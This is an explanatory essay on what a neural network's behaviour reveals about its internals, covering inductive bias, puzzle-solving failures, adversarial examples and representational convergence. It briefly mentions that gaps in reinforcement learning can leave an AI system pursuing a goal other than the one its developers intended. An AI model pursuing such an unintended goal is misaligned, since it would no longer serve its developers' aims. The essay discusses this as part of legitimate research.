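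*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the locality comes from the image data. This is plausible because neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colors, and distant ones provide less additional information. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simple statistical model of images where each pixel depends directly only on those near it, the error from ignoring everything beyond a certain distance shrinks exponentially as that distance grows.

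Which network is ideal depends on the data it should match. If the target is a fixed set of training images, the ideal network uses the whole image and reproduces the training images. But a network that uses only nearby pixels may be close to ideal for the much larger population of images from which the training set came. Locality can therefore make a network worse at its literal objective but better at what its developers wanted.

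Levine and Weiss (2026) report in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that the architecture still makes a large difference. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and had each generate images from the same noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers, produced new and fairly realistic faces. Pooling layers shrink the image so that later layers can combine information from a wider area. A version with four pooling layers mostly copied training photographs, and a version with two produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which limits how much information each layer can carry, blurred the faces even though the network could still draw on the same area of the image.

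Neither the statistics of the data nor locality can fully explain the results, because all these networks had the same data, and networks with equally large patches produced different results. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when its architecture's bias suits the kind of images it has to produce. They used very few images, which makes copying easier, so we can't infer from their results how much the number of pooling layers would matter with millions of images.

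Most current image generators also use attention, which can connect distant parts of an image directly. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with one such network and found a median r² of 0.77. This is lower than for purely convolutional networks but well above the 0.48 for the ideal network that only copies. The attention layers often seemed to turn the patch mosaic into a coherent object, but the theory does not yet explain how.

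### Which of several right answers

A task can also leave the answer open when a trained model is used, after its weights are fixed. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have to sit in seats 1, 2 and 3, and the only rule is that Cat may not have seat 3. Four arrangements are correct. If a solver seats people in alphabetical order and tries the lowest seat first, Ann gets seat 1 and Ben gets seat 2, which leaves Cat with the forbidden seat. The solver then goes back, moves Ben to seat 3 and gives Cat seat 2. A solver that starts with the person who has the fewest options gives Cat seat 1, Ann seat 2 and Ben seat 3.

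Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave larger puzzles of this kind to four language models with publicly available weights. Each puzzle had five items and five values, with two, four or six correct solutions. They told the models that any correct solution would do, and asked for an answer 32 times. In the puzzles with six solutions, a model's most frequent answer made up 58–72% of its correct ones. If the models had chosen at random, with each solution equally likely, the figure would have been 26%, which is higher than one sixth because some answer comes up more often than average in 32 random choices. Pairs of the three models in the main comparisons had the same most frequent answer on 63–81% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% by chance.

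The models could still find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution, the models gave it 95–100% of the time on average, even when they had rarely given it before. The added facts also made the puzzles easier, so this doesn't show that the models had considered those solutions the first time.

The favorite was usually the solution found by a search like the one that begins with Cat. This search starts with the item that has the fewest possible values, tries the values in the order the prompt lists them, and reports the first complete solution. Hou and Tang formed this hypothesis from earlier data and fixed its predictions for 48 new puzzles before running the models. Where the predictions differed from those of a search in name order, they matched 42–48% of the three main models' answers, compared with 11–16% for the name-order search. When they reversed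 the order in which the prompt listed the values, answers shifted by 42 to 49 percentage points toward the solution that the hypothesized search now reached first.

The rule describes the answers, not the computation that produced them. The puzzle also mentions an item more often when it has few possible values, so the models may have attended to the mentions instead of counting options. Many answers fit none of the search procedures that Hou and Tang considered, and the rule explained less in puzzles written in ordinary language.

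These results complicate Simon's claim that we can learn little about a system's inner structure from its successful behavior. All of these answers were correct, but the model's choice among them was evidence about its strategy. Simon's inference works best when a task has a single best response. When several responses are equally good, something about the system determines which of the options set by the environment it chooses, even when it makes no errors.

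The strategy may still come from the environment the model trained in. Starting with the most constrained part of a problem is standard advice, and it is how Simon's solver made quick progress on DONALD + GERALD. Hou and Tang suggest that such shared conventions may explain why different models agree. One family of models already had the bias after learning to imitate good answers, before any reinforcement learning. Hou and Tang did not test a model trained only to predict text, so they could not tell whether the bias starts earlier.

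### Whether richer data close the gap

Defenders of task-based explanation can reply that the gap comes from having too little data. In the seven-bit problem, only two rules fit the data once a network has seen 127 of the 128 inputs. Large language models learn from trillions of words that cover a huge variety of situations, so perhaps inductive bias matters less as models grow.

More training data helps settle any disagreement between rules that shows up in that data. If a rule is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it fits *m* random examples is (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time has a 53% chance of fitting 64 examples and about a 0.004% chance of fitting 1,000. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that image-generating networks trained on separate parts of a dataset differ less as the dataset grows,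 which is consistent with this. But networks that share an architecture also share its biases, so their agreement doesn't show that the data alone produced it.

The reply fails when two rules agree on everything in the training distribution, because ε is then zero and no amount of data from it can rule out either one. A million more questions like "Will the dog bark?" would not separate the two rules for forming questions, but a few like "Will the dog that can swim bark?" might. The variety of the data therefore matters more than its quantity, but variety helps only if it includes cases where the rules disagree. Such gaps also occur in reinforcement learning, where they can leave a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended.

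Larger training sets are more likely to contain the relevant examples, but the models trained on them are also put to more uses. People ask language models to do things that hardly anyone had written about when the models were trained. The gap between training data and uses will close only if the data become more varied faster than the uses do, and nobody has a good measure of either. For some uses, the gap cannot close. For example, if a prompt has six correct answers and the user accepts any of them, no amount of data about which answers are correct can determine which one the model should give.

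Earlier training can also supply the bias for later training. Previous research cited in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) concluded that training on ordinary text first gives a network a bias toward sentence structure. The network then applies this bias to a task whose own examples leave the behavior open, much as a person would. Inductive bias still matters in that case, but it now comes from the earlier data. A defender of task-based explanation could fairly count this as a success, provided that the direction of the bias can be predicted from those data.

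### Experiments that would decide it

To find out whether bias matters less with scale, researchers could train networks of several architectures and sizes on increasing amounts of data in which two cues, such as texture and shape, always agree and are equally informative. They would repeat the training from many random starting points for each condition, then test the networks on images where the cues conflict. If networks of different architectures still relied on different cues with the largest datasets, more data would not have removed the differences between their biases. If they all relied on the same cue, they would have come to share a bias, but the training task would still not have determined it.

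A second set of runs would include a small proportion of images that separate the cues, to measure how many such images it takes to reverse a network's preference. If that number fell as networks grew, developers could correct an unwanted bias with a modest amount of well-chosen data. If it rose, a bias would become harder to remove in larger networks, even while their scores on ordinary tests improved.

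For diffusion models, researchers could rearrange the pixels of every training image in the same way, so that former neighbors end up far apart. Those pixels would still be statistically related, but they would no longer be adjacent. If locality comes from the data, a network without built-in locality should learn to use the scattered pixels that were once neighbors, and should produce about the same images as before once the pixels are returned to their original positions. A convolutional network should do much worse, because its filters would combine pixels that are only weakly related.

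## What failures under difficult conditions reveal

Researchers can make a task harder until a neural network fails, then study what the failure shows about the network's inner environment, much as an overload tests the bridge in Simon's example. This is much easier than tracing its circuits, but a network can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how it is built.

### How Simon used errors

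Simon based his claim that short-term memory is small partly on people's errors in the DONALD + GERALD puzzle. He thought such errors would reveal almost nothing about neurons. He remarked that even building a desk calculator into the brain would hardly change the assumptions needed to predict how people solve the puzzle.

He found the same limit in other tasks. In one kind of experiment, people see cards whose figures vary in shape, color, size and so on, and try to work out which single property, such as "yellow", the experimenter has in mind. They classify each card and are then told whether they were right. With eight features with two possible values each, there are 16 possible answers. Each card rules out about half of those that remain, so about four cards could be enough, but people who had about four seconds per card and no paper needed many more.

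Simon attributed this to the small size of short-term memory and the time it takes to store anything more permanently. He predicted that people who had learned the efficient strategy could apply it without paper if they had 20 or 30 seconds per card. He had not run that experiment, but it would be a good test because the extra time relieves the suspected limit. People also fail to discover strategies that a teacher could easily show them, and Simon warned against confusing what people have learned with the built-in properties of the mind. A fair test would therefore teach everyone the strategy and vary only the time.

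### Four sources of failure

A network may fail because of a mismatch between training and use, a limit of its architecture, missing data, or a fault in the test or harness. Each cause suggests a different remedy.

| Source of failure | Example | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between training and use | A model "corrects" an unusual word that the user intended | Train the model for the new use |
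| Limiting property of the architecture | A model has to answer before it can finish a long calculation | Change the architecture, or give the model a way around the limit |
| Missing data | A model has rarely met a particular cipher | Add examples of that cipher |
| Fault in the test or harness | A puzzle has no solution, or the software cuts off the answer | Repair the test or the software |

McCoy and colleagues use the human taste for fatty food to illustrate a mismatch. The taste was useful when fatty food was scarce, but it can do harm where donuts are always available. They illustrate a limiting property with the blind spot in human vision, which exists because the optic nerve leaves the eye at a point with no light-sensitive cells. Practice at seeing won't fill this gap, although people can compensate by moving their eyes.

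A failure caused by missing data can still be evidence about the inner environment, which includes what the network has learned. GPT-4 decoded common shift ciphers but not rare ones, which suggests that it had not learned a general procedure for all shifts. This does not show that its architecture was incapable of such a procedure. Claims that a failure exposes a network's "structure" often leave unclear whether the word refers to what the network has learned or to what its architecture can do.

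### Separating rare tasks from long ones

Changing a cipher's shift from 13 to 12 mainly makes the task less familiar, since McCoy and colleagues found a shift of 13 over 100 times as common in web text. Longer multiplications also appear less often in text, but they require more steps too. If a model multiplies two-digit numbers well and ten-digit numbers badly, we cannot tell from that result whether the rarity or the extra steps were responsible.

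Researchers can separate the two by varying each independently. For example, they could give a model short and long messages in both ciphers, with answers that are equally probable as text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model decodes each letter correctly 99.9% of the time with a shift of 13 and 98% of the time with a shift of 12. If its errors are independent, it decodes the whole message correctly this often:

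| | 20 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Common cipher (shift of 13) | 98% | 90% |
| Rare cipher (shift of 12) | 67% | 13% |

In this example, the gap between the ciphers grows from 31 points to 77 even though length had no effect on any single letter. A growing gap therefore doesn't show that long messages pose a special problem for the rare cipher, and researchers should also compare the error rate per letter. If that rate is higher for the rare cipher but stays the same as messages grow, missing data is a good explanation. If it rises with length in both ciphers, the model probably has some difficulty with long tasks that familiarity doesn't remove.

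### Text split into tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, not letters. Suppose "banana" is split into "ban" and "ana". The network gets one number for each piece, and the numbers don't encode the spelling. To count the letter *a*, the network must have learned how each piece is spelled, perhaps from texts that spell words out letter by letter.

Tokenization doesn't fully explain some counting errors. McCoy and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. Splitting the text into tokens might explain why it miscounted, but not why it answered 30 in both cases. One plausible reason is that 30 appears much more often in text than 29 does.

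Singh and Strouse (2024) studied a related problem with numbers, which is how the grouping of digits into tokens affects arithmetic. A model that groups digits in threes from the left receives 7384 + 5561 as 738|4 + 556|1 and has to answer 129|45. The sum has an extra digit, so the first token of the answer covers different place values from the first tokens of the inputs. Grouping from the right gives 7|384 + 5|561 = 12|945, where each token of the answer is the sum of the corresponding input tokens. Commas can force right-to-left grouping without changing the sum, so they are a good way to test whether grouping causes the arithmetic errors.

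Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested arithmetic and other repetitive tasks on three reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, their prompt made the models break each number into separate digits before adding. All three models still became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Token boundaries therefore can't be the only cause of errors in long addition.

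### A fixed number of layers

To produce one token, a network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. This can limit how many steps it completes when each step needs the result of the one before. In one of Raju and Netrapalli's tasks, the model starts with a number *C*, multiplies it by one given number, adds another, and repeats this with new numbers. If each layer could do one such step, a network with four layers could do four steps before producing its answer.

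Some long chains have shortcuts. Suppose the first step produces A₁*C* + B₁, and the second multiplies this by A₂ and adds B₂. The result is

A₂A₁*C* + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

which is again one multiplication and one addition. A network could merge neighboring pairs of steps simultaneously, then merge the results in pairs, and so reduce ten steps to one in four rounds. Doubling the length of the chain would add only one round. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) concerns transformers whose number of layers grows this slowly with the length of the input. But a finished network cannot add layers when it meets a longer problem, and some problems have no known shortcut.

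Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit in principle. Each result a model writes down becomes part of its input, and the model runs all its layers again to produce the next token. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs, including some by Merrill and Sabharwal, that a transformer could do tasks like these without error if it had unlimited precision and could write as many steps as it needed.

The three models from 2025 all reasoned in writing, yet their accuracy on repeated multiplication and addition fell as the chain grew longer. Something other than a shortage of layers must explain at least part of that decline. So when a model that reasons in writing fails on a long chain, we can't infer from the failure alone that it has too few layers.

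### Limited use of long contexts

The model may have trouble finding what it needs as its output grows. The next step of a long addition requires only two digits and a carry, but the model has to pick them out from many similar tokens. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that attention never selects the relevant tokens perfectly, so irrelevant ones contribute small errors. These errors accumulate over the task, and the model writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold.

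To turn this into a formula, they treat the largest error in a response as having *q* components, each drawn from a bell curve that widens in proportion to the task's length, *c*. The accuracy is the probability that the total error stays below the threshold. When *q* = 2, their formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(*r c*²)</sup>

where *r* is a noise rate. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at a length of 20, 98% at 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model with a constant chance of error at each step, and the same 63% at a length of 100, would score about 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Steadily accumulating noise therefore produces a plateau followed by a steep fall, which could look on a graph like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

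Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fit well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt required one particular method, the model's accuracy followed the formula.

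They also tried to relieve the suspected limit. For multiplication, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 352 became 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2 and every digit was labeled with its place. This made Flash more accurate than it had been before, and more accurate than the generally stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

This improvement is better evidence than the curves. Raju and Netrapalli estimated *r* and *q* separately for each model and task, and a version of the formula in which the noise grows more slowly fit about as well. But they did not measure attention inside the models, and the tags also changed the multiplication method, so the tags may have helped for another reason.

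*SokoBench* (2026) found a similar decline in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares. Models were fairly accurate in short test corridors, but their accuracy fell rapidly as the corridors got longer, until they failed completely. The study suggests that small errors accumulate. As with ciphers, a model that writes and runs a program can avoid many of these errors.

### Adversarial examples

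An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. A classifier that recognized a dog in a photograph may confidently call it a cat after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers had proposed several causes, including overfitting and networks' nearly linear response to small changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead traced much of this weakness to the training data.

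"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that computes a number from an image *x*. Let the label *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. Suppose a faint pattern averages +2 in dogs and −2 in cats, and an attacker can shift it by 3. The pattern distinguishes the animals in ordinary photographs, but the attacker can lower its value in a typical dog image to −1, on the cats' side of zero. Training for accuracy does not penalize a network for using such a pattern.

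To test whether real images contain useful patterns of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each image in a training set. They altered the image slightly until a standard network gave it that label, and then trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels. To a person, the images looked unchanged and wrongly labeled, but the new network classified unaltered test images well. If the alterations had reflected only quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned anything about real photographs from them.

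In another experiment, they rebuilt the images to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable resistance. The same training procedure had produced vulnerable networks from the original images, so the vulnerability had to come partly from the data.

The apparent internal flaw was therefore largely a successful adaptation to the training distribution. It looks like a failure to people because they classify images by other features. However, people may partly recognize some of the altered patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes research in which people guessed the labels computers would give at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested.

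Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to separate examples that exploit predictive patterns in the data from those that exploit blind spots in one network, which they call *adversarial bugs*. They attacked one network and checked how the altered images affected four others with the same design but different random starting weights. If the others also changed their answers, the attack had probably altered a pattern in the data; otherwise, it had probably found a bug.

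The kind of weakness the attacks exploited depended on how much they altered the image. When the changes were very small, a sizable share of the successful attacks on ordinary networks exploited bugs. Most successful attacks that made larger changes exploited patterns in the data. The bug-based attacks were also less stable. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of color, the network returned about 86% of their images to the original label, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary attack. But the five networks shared an architecture as well as their data, so an example that fools all of them could also reflect a common inductive bias.

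Crawford and colleagues also found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile patterns. Under a standard attack, a network trained on such images was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly to resist attacks. This result weakens the evidence from the experiment with rebuilt images, but not from the one with apparently wrong labels, which they reproduced.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look to the inner environment to explain adversarial examples. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep them all separate. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but activating one then changes the readings for the other two by −0.5. An attacker might exploit this interference. In toy models, Gorton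 and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed how vulnerable the models were, and that training against attacks changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the second effect, so it remains open whether superposition causes the vulnerability of realistic networks.

Both explanations may be partly right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training against attacks makes a network abandon fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. In artificial data with known fragile features, the network dropped exactly those features. On this account, the data supply the fragile patterns, and the network's limited dimensions determine how much those patterns interfere with each other.

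### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A single report can also combine several kinds of failure. In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

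Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve, and counted every answer to them as a failure.

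Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. A solution for 12 disks therefore needs about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 needs about 82,000. Most of the models could produce at most 64,000 tokens, so they would have failed at 13 disks even if they could solve the puzzle perfectly.

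But most models failed before nine disks, where the answer needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they were highly accurate, though he could afford only a few trials. But writing that program is a different task, because it requires a short, well-known procedure, while listing the moves requires keeping track of the disks over hundreds of steps.

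In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models usually made a mistake long before the end. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first error came at around move 40. Randomness in choosing tokens did not explain the collapse either, because DeepSeek-R1 failed even when it always chose the most probable token.

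These numbers are also evidence against a constant error rate. At one error every 40 moves, only about 46% of five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, would be correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen with the size of the puzzle, whether because of accumulated noise, unfamiliarity with larger puzzles or something else.

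Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still had trouble at about eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves lead to a solution. The output limit therefore explained only part of the Tower of Hanoi result, and the supposed collapse on large River Crossing puzzles occurred because the original test included puzzles with no solution.

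The remaining errors may have more than one cause. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models an algorithm did not help, which suggests that the models have trouble carrying out steps. Raju and Netrapalli also supplied an algorithm, and shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy still fell with length, as their noise formula predicts.

*LEAD* (2026) examined individual errors by OpenAI's o4-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to change places along a line. Most of the model's errors on the Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves. On Checkers Jumping, most errors came after the model had chosen a correct move, when it wrote down the wrong position, often by miscopying a long block of identical checkers. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi are easier to track because they have different numbers. Similar drops in accuracy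 on two tasks can therefore come from different weaknesses in the same model.

Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggested that missing training data might explain why models managed 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, whose larger versions are probably rare on the web. They concluded that we cannot easily say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data. The same problem affects their broader conclusion, since larger versions of a puzzle are likely to be rarer than smaller ones.

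### From a failure to a limit

An engineer who finds a broken bridge has to know what load it was carrying before drawing conclusions about the steel. Researchers who see a network fail similarly have to check that the problem has a solution, that a correct answer fits within the output limit, and that the model received everything it needed from the harness. They then have to vary length and familiarity separately, as in the cipher example.

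Similar failures in different models are not enough to identify the cause. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) again found that accuracy collapsed as puzzles became more complex, at similar points and with similar errors across models. The study suggests that the structure of the task matters more than differences between models. But language models generally share much of their architecture and training text, so either of these could also cause similar errors.

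The strongest test eases one suspected limit and changes nothing else. Researchers could improve the multiplication experiment by keeping the method of multiplication the same and comparing tags that give each digit's place with equally long tags that give no useful information. If only the informative tags helped, difficulty in finding the right digits would be a much better explanation than the change of method.

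A limit found in one task should help to predict failures in another, as Simon's limit on short-term memory does. The noise rate *r* has not yet passed such a test. Its size depends on how researchers measure task length, but the ratio between two models' noise rates on the same task does not. If *r* describes how precisely each model's attention works, the ratio between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro should be similar in list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, provided that both models use the same method. If the ratio varied widely, *r* would describe how a particular model handles a particular task, and would be much weaker evidence of a general limit in the model's attention.

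## Whether greater capability ties a network's internals to its task

On Simon's account, a network's behavior should reveal less of its inner environment as the network improves. But quite different inner environments can do the same job, so his account gives no reason to expect good networks to be alike inside. Some researchers now claim that they are. If so, someone who understood a demanding enough task could predict much of what happens inside any network that performs it well.

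One of Simon's examples illustrates the difference between the two claims. A device that counts to a thousand could be a ratcheted wheel with a notch every twenty minutes of arc (1,080 notches), or a row of ten switches that represents numbers in binary. The numbers 511 and 512 are one notch apart on the wheel, but in binary they are 0111111111 and 1000000000, so all ten switches differ. The devices behave identically but have different *representations*, the internal patterns that encode each number. The task still constrains the internals, because any such counter needs at least a thousand distinguishable states. People who expect networks to converge think that harder tasks constrain the internals much more.

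### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Their main argument is what Cao and Yamins named the *contravariance principle*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it as the claim that an easy goal has many solutions and a challenging goal has fewer. Suppose training could produce any of a million candidate networks, and only a tenth of them can perform any given task. If the tasks are independent, requiring a network to perform three of them leaves 1,000 candidates, and requiring six leaves one.

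The tasks have to be nearly independent for this to work. If the same tenth of the candidates can do all three, 100,000 networks remain, and adding more tasks of the same kind will not reduce that number. Translating into French and translating into Spanish, for example, probably make many of the same demands on a network.

The set of candidates also must not grow faster than the tasks shrink it. If each weight could take only two values, a network with *n* weights would have 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible settings. Ten extra weights would multiply that number by 1,024, slightly more than enough to cancel the effect of the three tasks. Counting settings exaggerates the problem, because many settings differ only trivially, for instance when two units swap places along with their connections. But the argument depends on the number of solutions that really differ, which is much harder to count.

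Even a short list of survivors might include both the wheel and the switches, because tests of counting check only outputs and so can't rule out either device. Two networks can also give the same outputs but differ inside. Suppose two units in a network respond to picture A with the activities (0, 0), to B with (1, 0) and to C with (0, 1.2), so that A's nearest neighbor is B. If the first unit's activity is doubled and the weights that carry it to the next layer are halved, every output stays the same, but B is now at a distance of 2 from A, and C, still at 1.2, is nearer.

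Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyze this freedom in linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to encode an input and reconstruct it. They prove that, under an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine how strongly a network stretches its representation. Two runs will therefore almost never agree exactly on distances, and more data will not change this, but a penalty on large weights will bring them into agreement. In these networks, the agreement comes from the training procedure, since the task alone does not produce it.

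### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", even when they train on different kinds of data. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, pictures and captions are shadows of the same events, and a good enough network would recover their structure from either.

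They suggest three causes. The first is the growing number of tasks, and they regard text prediction as many tasks in itself. The second is capacity, since two large networks are more likely than two small ones to be able to express the best solution. The third is a bias toward simple solutions, which they expect to grow stronger as networks get larger.

Greater capacity alone weakens the contravariance argument, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues rely on the bias toward simplicity to select among these solutions. Their explanation therefore depends partly on the learner, and the experiments with English questions showed that networks with different architectures can be biased toward different solutions.

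Huh and colleagues compared networks that have different units by examining which inputs each network represents as similar. They used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar patterns in a vision model and the ten other captions most similar to its own in a language model. The score is the fraction of the ten pictures whose captions are also on the caption list, so three matches give 0.3.

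They found that language models that predicted text better also had internal representations more similar to those of vision models, including ones never trained on text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another than weak models did.

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbors. That is well above the score of about 0.01 that two unrelated models would get on the 1,024 pairs in this test, but it means that fewer than two neighbors in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Part of it could come from the captions, which omit most of what a picture contains. More detailed captions did increase the agreement.

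### How much survives better measures

Larger models can also appear more similar to one another than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. First, a common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs, and its value rises with the number of dimensions in their representations even when the models are unrelated. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

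To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took a score that only about 5% of these comparisons exceeded as the threshold *c*. If *s* is the real score, then

calibrated score = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

or zero if *s* is below *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

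Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Unlike CKA, neighbor overlap considers only small neighborhoods and ignores distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences with a measure that covers all inputs but still ignores distances. They found each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all inputs, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap generally rose with model size, even after calibration.

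You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbor or link when the two models disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% disagreement cut the weight to about 39%. Average scores fell to 39% of their former value for neighbors and 35% for trees, and at a setting ten times as strict they fell below 6%. A stricter requirement is bound to lower the scores, but their increase with model size also flattened, which is more informative.

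Shi and colleagues question the evidence from minimum spanning trees. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats a comparison of nearest neighbors and adds little evidence about larger structure.

Shi and colleagues also question how Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA. The threshold depends on the pair of layers that scores highest by chance, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration turned a positive trend of CKA with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. Networks may therefore be converging on distances after all, but the present measures do not show whether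 they are.

Networks could also agree about neighbors but not distances simply because they had different training objectives. In an idealized model, Shi and colleagues compare two objectives that both reward a network for placing related inputs close together. If the first gives a squared distance *D*, the second gives

2(1 − e<sup>−*D*/(2*t*)</sup>)

where *t* is a setting of the first objective. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Their order is the same, so all the neighbors are too, but the largest is no longer four times the smallest. This theory covers a narrow case, and trained networks that did not meet its assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

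### What pictures and text have in common

The agreement about neighbors is rather coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbor may be the only other vehicle. With millions of pictures, its nearest neighbor in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared each item's ten nearest neighbors in sets of increasing size. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

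Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbors among 15 million are much closer to the original picture than ten among 1,024, so the larger set tests for finer agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. Networks can therefore reach fine agreement, and they do so much more readily when they work with the same kind of data.

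Missing information in the captions explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues gave language models captions of up to 500 words, but agreement with vision models stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. Agreement about the full ordering of distances remained at 51–58% of that between vision models. It was much closer for broad categories, such as whether dogs are more like wolves than like teapots.

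They also checked whether the original trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in all. Recent models scored higher than older ones on tests of reasoning and general knowledge but were no more similar to vision models. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or by a closely related test of common sense. Similarity to vision models may therefore depend more on how well a model has adapted to its training task than on its general capability. The evidence for this is limited because recent models score so close together on the older tests.

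The best-supported finding is that the better a language model predicts text, the more its rough grouping of things resembles a vision model's. This is some evidence that different training data can lead to similar internal structure, but it is far from showing that the models share a single representation.

### A common way of encoding structure

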